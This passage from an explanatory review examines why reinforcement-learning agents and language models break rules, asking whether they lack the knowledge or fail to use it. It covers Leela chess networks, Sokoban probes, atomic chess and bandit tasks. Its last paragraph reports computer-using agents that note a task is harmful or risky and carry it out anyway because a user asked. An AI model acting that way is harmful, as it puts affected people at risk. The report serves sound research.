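An agent does not need to succeed on each rule during training to learn it. In one run, a model never tried the other tool on one of the nine rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. The researchers suggest that a success on any puzzle strengthens the same part of the network because all the puzzles share a pattern, but they did not look inside the models to check.

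Changing the learning rate or the optimiser changed how many successful groups a run needed, but the number of successful groups was still the best predictor in all thirteen versions of the training. The experiments used only GRPO, on models of up to 85 million parameters, so they don't show that the figure of 35 holds for PPO or for the defenders. If runs regularly learned an action with almost no expected successes, or failed to learn one with hundreds, the count would be the wrong explanation.

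### Which causes fit the empty-set result

A shortage of attempts at the right action is the least likely cause, because a defender has only two options and should choose each fairly often before it has learned anything. The puzzle experiments also show that training has no effect when every attempt succeeds, which is nearly the case here. With K = 20, a defender that spares a lone piece at level 2 and then chooses at random loses about once in 131,000 games. Since it nearly always wins whichever set it destroys, it has almost nothing to learn from unless the reward favours quick wins.

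Policy confounding is also an unlikely explanation for failures on pieces near the bottom. Against the disjoint support attacker, a defender can't meet those pieces however it plays, so its own habits can't have removed them from training. Habits could matter for lone pieces higher up, because the way a defender plays might change how often they appear. DQN should be less prone to policy confounding than PPO or A2C, so comparing the algorithms' failures would help test this explanation.

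Missing experience can explain violations on low levels, and if the defenders trained only against the optimal attacker, it can also explain some of the increase with K. It does not explain why the network errs in one direction or the other on a piece that never appeared alone in training, but a substitute rule can. The one-sided rule produces violations that become more common on taller boards without losing any winnable games, and small errors in the weights for low levels would have a similar effect. A collection of local rules also fits, but only if the lower levels are harder to learn, so it depends on one of the other explanations. The empty-set rule does not involve parity, which probably made Nim difficult.

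The published plot is not enough to distinguish the remaining explanations, but two changes to training could help do so. Some games could start with a lone piece at a low level, and quick wins could earn more reward. If the extra starts removed the violations only when quick wins earned more, a large part of the cause would be that quick and slow wins had earned the same reward. If the extra starts were still needed when quick wins earned more, the defenders had lacked experience. If violations remained after both changes, that would suggest a problem in how the network learns small differences between levels.

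## Agents that know a rule and still break it

An agent can break a rule because it has not learned it, as explanations based on training usually assume, or because it fails to use what it knows. An agent without the knowledge has nothing inside it that separates the right action from the wrong one, whereas in an agent with the knowledge, something else must be determining the action. The mistake looks the same from the outside, but the repairs can differ, because explaining a rule again does little for an agent that already knows it.

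### Chess programs with several parts

In Leela Chess Zero, as in AlphaZero, the network's policy output, its value output and the search can conflict on the same position. Zhou and Riis, whose Nim agents struggled with the nim-sum, also gave Leela a position in which White can force checkmate in two moves. White sacrifices the queen, Black has to capture it, and White mates with a knight.

The policy output gave the queen sacrifice a probability of 16%. It gave 61% to the knight move, which works only after the sacrifice, so a player that relied on this output alone would have missed the mate. The value output did better, estimating White's winning chance at 79% after the sacrifice and 36% after the immediate knight move. The search turned to the sacrifice after examining 11 positions and found the mate after 15.

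In another position, from a game between Leela and the chess program Stockfish, White could force mate in five moves. The search had not found the mate after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis attribute this to poor guidance from the policy output, but that output gave the winning move 16.5%, about the same as it gave the queen sacrifice. The larger difference was in the value output. It put White's chances at 63.5% after the winning move and 64.5% after the move the policy rated highest, so it did little to direct the search towards the winning move.

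Which part of the program should get credit for a rule such as "play a forced mate when you have one" depends on what the tester wants to know. An opponent only cares about the move the whole program plays. Someone studying what the network learned has to examine the network's outputs separately. Programmers wrote the search and gave it the rules of chess, so it detects a checkmate when it reaches one, however little the network has learned. Zhou and Riis note that the search in a traditional chess program would typically find the mate in five almost instantly.

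Testing only the policy output can also underestimate what the network has learned. In the two-move mate, the policy output broke the rule, but the same network's value output clearly favoured the right move.

### Reading a concept from a network

When an agent has no second output to consult, researchers can look at its activations, the numbers that the units inside its network produce. A linear probe is a small program meant to detect a concept from these numbers. For each possible answer k, it multiplies each activation in g by the matching weight in w_k and adds up the results to get a score, w_k · g. It then picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers adjust the probe's weights to make its answers as accurate as possible, but leave the network unchanged.

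In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Each layer of the network holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A probe with 160 weights predicted from these numbers which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did.

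A probe may succeed by calculating the answer itself. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the raw board, and these did far worse. The same check would be essential in the attacker–defender game, where a linear probe could calculate the difference in potential perfectly from the raw board. A probe would probably succeed on an untrained defender too, because 300 random units preserve most of the information in a dozen inputs. Reading this difference from a trained defender's activations would therefore be weak evidence of what the defender had learned.

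A probe that beats the raw-board comparison shows that the network represents a concept, but the agent may not use that concept to choose its actions. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Bush and colleagues did this by adding the probe's weights for a given answer to the activations at chosen squares. They used 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. When they edited the last layer to represent the long route, the agent solved the level that way 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for edits of similar size taken from random probes.

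Accurate probes don't always give this kind of control. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested the same type of agent on much harder levels. They scored their probes by F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with both false alarms and misses. A probe for the direction of boxes scored 86, and editing the activations with it changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases. A probe for the agent's own direction scored 72, but editing with it worked in only 7% of cases.

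A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the agent may have been using the concept even though the edit failed. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that their edits may have failed partly because they changed only one square, leaving contradictory information about the others.

### Correct moves that later layers discard

The most direct evidence that a network can find the right action and then choose another comes from a newer Leela network with 15 layers. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed each layer's activations to the policy output without the contributions of later layers, to see which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped early.

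The researchers tested the network, without search, on chess puzzles with one clearly best line of play. In 8,648 of them, which the researchers call forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer chose the right first move but the full network did not. Nearly half the solutions ended in checkmate. The researchers kept only puzzles in which the full network, once the right first move had been played, gave each of its own later moves in the solution a probability above 50%. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was also higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the network chose.

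An early layer could still pick the right move by luck. The layers in the middle of the network play weakly and tend to choose attacking moves. Since 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, a layer biased towards attacking moves would solve many of them without calculating anything.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore looked for signs of calculation. Earlier research had found a part of the network that passes information from the square where a solution's third move lands back to the square where its first move lands. Sandmann and colleagues cut only the connection between those two squares. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, this affected the right move's probability more than cutting that part's other 4,095 connections together. In puzzles where there was separate evidence of looking ahead and the right move was still the top choice just before the last layer, cutting the connection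 removed the move from the top 29.9% of the time. Looking ahead therefore contributed to the solutions, although the right move often stayed on top without this connection.

A preference for safe play seems to override the solution. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and less on attacking the opponent's. When the researchers edited a late layer to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved.

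However, the edit did more than uncover hidden solutions, because it also let the network solve 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. It probably made the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. The result is good evidence that caution caused the mistakes, but weaker evidence that the network had already found the answer in every puzzle the edit recovered.

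The reward does not explain the mistakes. Leela's policy output learns to match the moves that its search examines most, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, so training would have corrected the network if these positions had come up, but they most likely never did. The cautious habit was presumably useful in the games Leela played, and nothing in training taught the network when not to follow it.

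### Language models that state a rule and break it

Nobody told Leela or the defenders the rules that testers later checked, so an agent that broke one may never have discovered it. Testers can give a language model a rule in words. If the model then breaks the rule, it has at least seen it, though it may have misunderstood it or failed to work out what follows from it.

Atomic chess has a rule that conflicts with a model's habits from ordinary chess. The board, pieces and move notation are the same, but a capture causes an explosion that removes the capturing piece and most adjacent pieces. A player whose king explodes loses. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti selected 200 positions in which the best ordinary move is a severe blunder under atomic rules. In 2026 they tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two language models, on these positions and measured how much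 each chosen move lowered the player's chance of winning. The average drop was 2.1 to 4.6 times larger under atomic rules than under ordinary rules, even though the instructions stated the atomic rule.

The models may just have less practice at atomic chess, so the ratio alone does not show that they ignored a rule they understood. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, by the same researchers, reports that performance collapsed when the instructions left out the rule, so the models must have been using it to some extent. More reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap was hidden in a comparison that also included positions where ordinary chess sense does not mislead.

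The models' written reasoning gives more specific evidence. Co and Konuganti found cases in which a model worked out that a move was bad under atomic rules and then played it. They call this unpropagated refutation. The model in these cases knows the rule and has applied it correctly to that move. A tester still has to check what the model concluded about the other moves, because it may have wrongly believed they were worse.

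Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured how often a model acts on a rule it can apply. The model chooses one of several buttons with unknown average rewards, 50 times in a row. To do well, it has to try enough buttons to find a good one. A well-known rule called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each button a score, for example

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n),

where x̄ is the button's average reward so far, n is the number of times the player has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. The player presses the button with the highest score, starting with any it has not tried. After 20 presses, a button that has averaged 0.5 over 16 presses scores 1.11, while one that has averaged 0.3 over 4 presses scores 1.52. The rule chooses the second button because its average is still uncertain.

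The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized language model from Google, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. They report that in these cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, while 58% of its choices were greedy (64% in their introduction). A greedy choice here means pressing the highest-scoring button among those already tried when an untried one should come first. Although the model had recalled the rule itself, its instructions also told it to follow the scores, so its greedy choices were errors and not a different strategy.

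Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller versions of the model, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They rewarded the models for the results of their choices and penalised answers that named no valid button. Both models came closer to the best possible total reward. The smaller one tried fewer of the buttons after 10,000 training updates than it had before training, but 12% more after 30,000. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%.

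The 87% figure comes from the largest model, which did not get this training, so these gains don't directly show a model starting to obey a rule it could already apply. An experiment without further training gives a better clue to what went wrong. The largest model nearly matched UCB when it had to try every button at the start. It could choose well among buttons it had tried, but did not try enough of them on its own.

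### Agents that answer before they are sure

In the button experiments, the model had to do a calculation before acting. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler rule, which is not to answer until the evidence leaves only one possibility. In one puzzle, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. Before each action, it writes down which cups could still hide the object. If it lists two cups, it should lift another cup before answering.

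The agents were instructed in their prompts to wait for enough evidence, but they often guessed anyway. Across three models and three sets of puzzles, the untrained agents answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own lists still contained several possible answers.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did not solve the problem, because a reward based on the final answer is the same for a lucky guess as for a justified answer. Sin and colleagues instead had a program calculate which answers the evidence still allowed and use that to score every action. With two cups left, lifting another one scored close to 0, while answering scored about −7 even if the guess was right. After this training, the agents answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where they should have waited.

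The agents improved mainly by waiting when their lists showed that the answer was still open. Their lists did not become consistently more accurate, each step gathered about as much evidence as before, and their answers were no more accurate for the same amount of evidence. This pattern is hard to explain as missing knowledge, because the agents' behaviour improved much more than their knowledge did.

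### Separating missing knowledge from unused knowledge

Several tests can help separate the two explanations, although an agent can have both problems at once.

| Test | If the knowledge is missing | If the agent has it but does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the relevant fact | The answer is often wrong | The answer is right even when the action is wrong |
| Supply the fact or procedure | Actions improve | Actions change little |
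| Let a program carry out the procedure the agent describes | The program fails too | The program succeeds |
| Train the agent's choices, then test its knowledge again | Actions improve only if knowledge does | Actions improve while knowledge stays much the same |

Different models can give very different results when asked for the fact. *PaperGuide (2026)* used a version of the button test with three buttons. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, identified the right button in only 13.7% of cases. It pressed that button in 41.6% of those cases, only slightly more often than the one in three expected from random choice. Not knowing the right button was therefore a far larger problem than knowing it and not pressing it.

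Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney's *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests language-model agents that help simulated patients to get care. Of the 921 runs that achieved everything the patient needed, 28% broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. The case summary given to the agents did not list the permission rules, so an agent could break a rule it didn't know. Two models often failed to find a valid sequence of steps but could follow one they were given. When the researchers supplied one, the share of runs that succeeded without breaking any rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other.

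The survey *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* describes models that write a correct algorithm for a problem but make mistakes when they try to follow it themselves. Running the algorithm on a computer avoids those mistakes, which separates a model's knowledge of a procedure from its ability to carry it out.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure unused knowledge directly. Their agent moves through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate where the agent believes it is, and inferred from its choices how much it values each situation. Their measure for an action a is

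R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))].

T(s, a) is the situation that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, g is the value the agent seems to give that situation, and E averages over the states the agent may believe it is in. If going up has an expected value of 0.7 and the agent instead goes left, which has an expected value of 0.1, then R is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

The average R fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before acting, although the probes' estimate of its position became less certain. Reasoning seems to have helped the agent act on what it knew without making it more certain about where it was. But the inferred values predicted the agent's choices poorly. On situations held back for testing, they predicted 29% of its actions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the measured gap may therefore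 come from errors in the inferred values. The study's simplest evidence, which avoids this problem, is that in three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to go that way.

The researchers also tried to change the agent's choice. Adding a sentence that recommended its second choice usually made the agent switch, even when it had been over 95% confident. Targeted edits to its activations produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random edits. As in Sokoban, the failed edits don't prove that the agent didn't use the information.

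Sometimes an agent that seems not to use its knowledge is missing a different kind of knowledge. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong (2026)* describes a fast language model that reads the state of a simulated household almost perfectly but often acts wrongly. Telling it the next sub-goal raised its performance by 16 percentage points, a gain that extra facts did not produce. The model knew where things were but not what to do next, so a failure to use what it knew only partly explains its errors.

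Some agents break a rule because they put something else first. *Just Do It!? (2025)* describes computer-using agents that name a safer option in their reasoning and then carry out the riskier request. Some noted that a task was impossible or harmful and went ahead because the user had asked for it. Such an agent takes the danger into account but gives the user's request more weight. To change its behaviour, a designer would have to change that priority.
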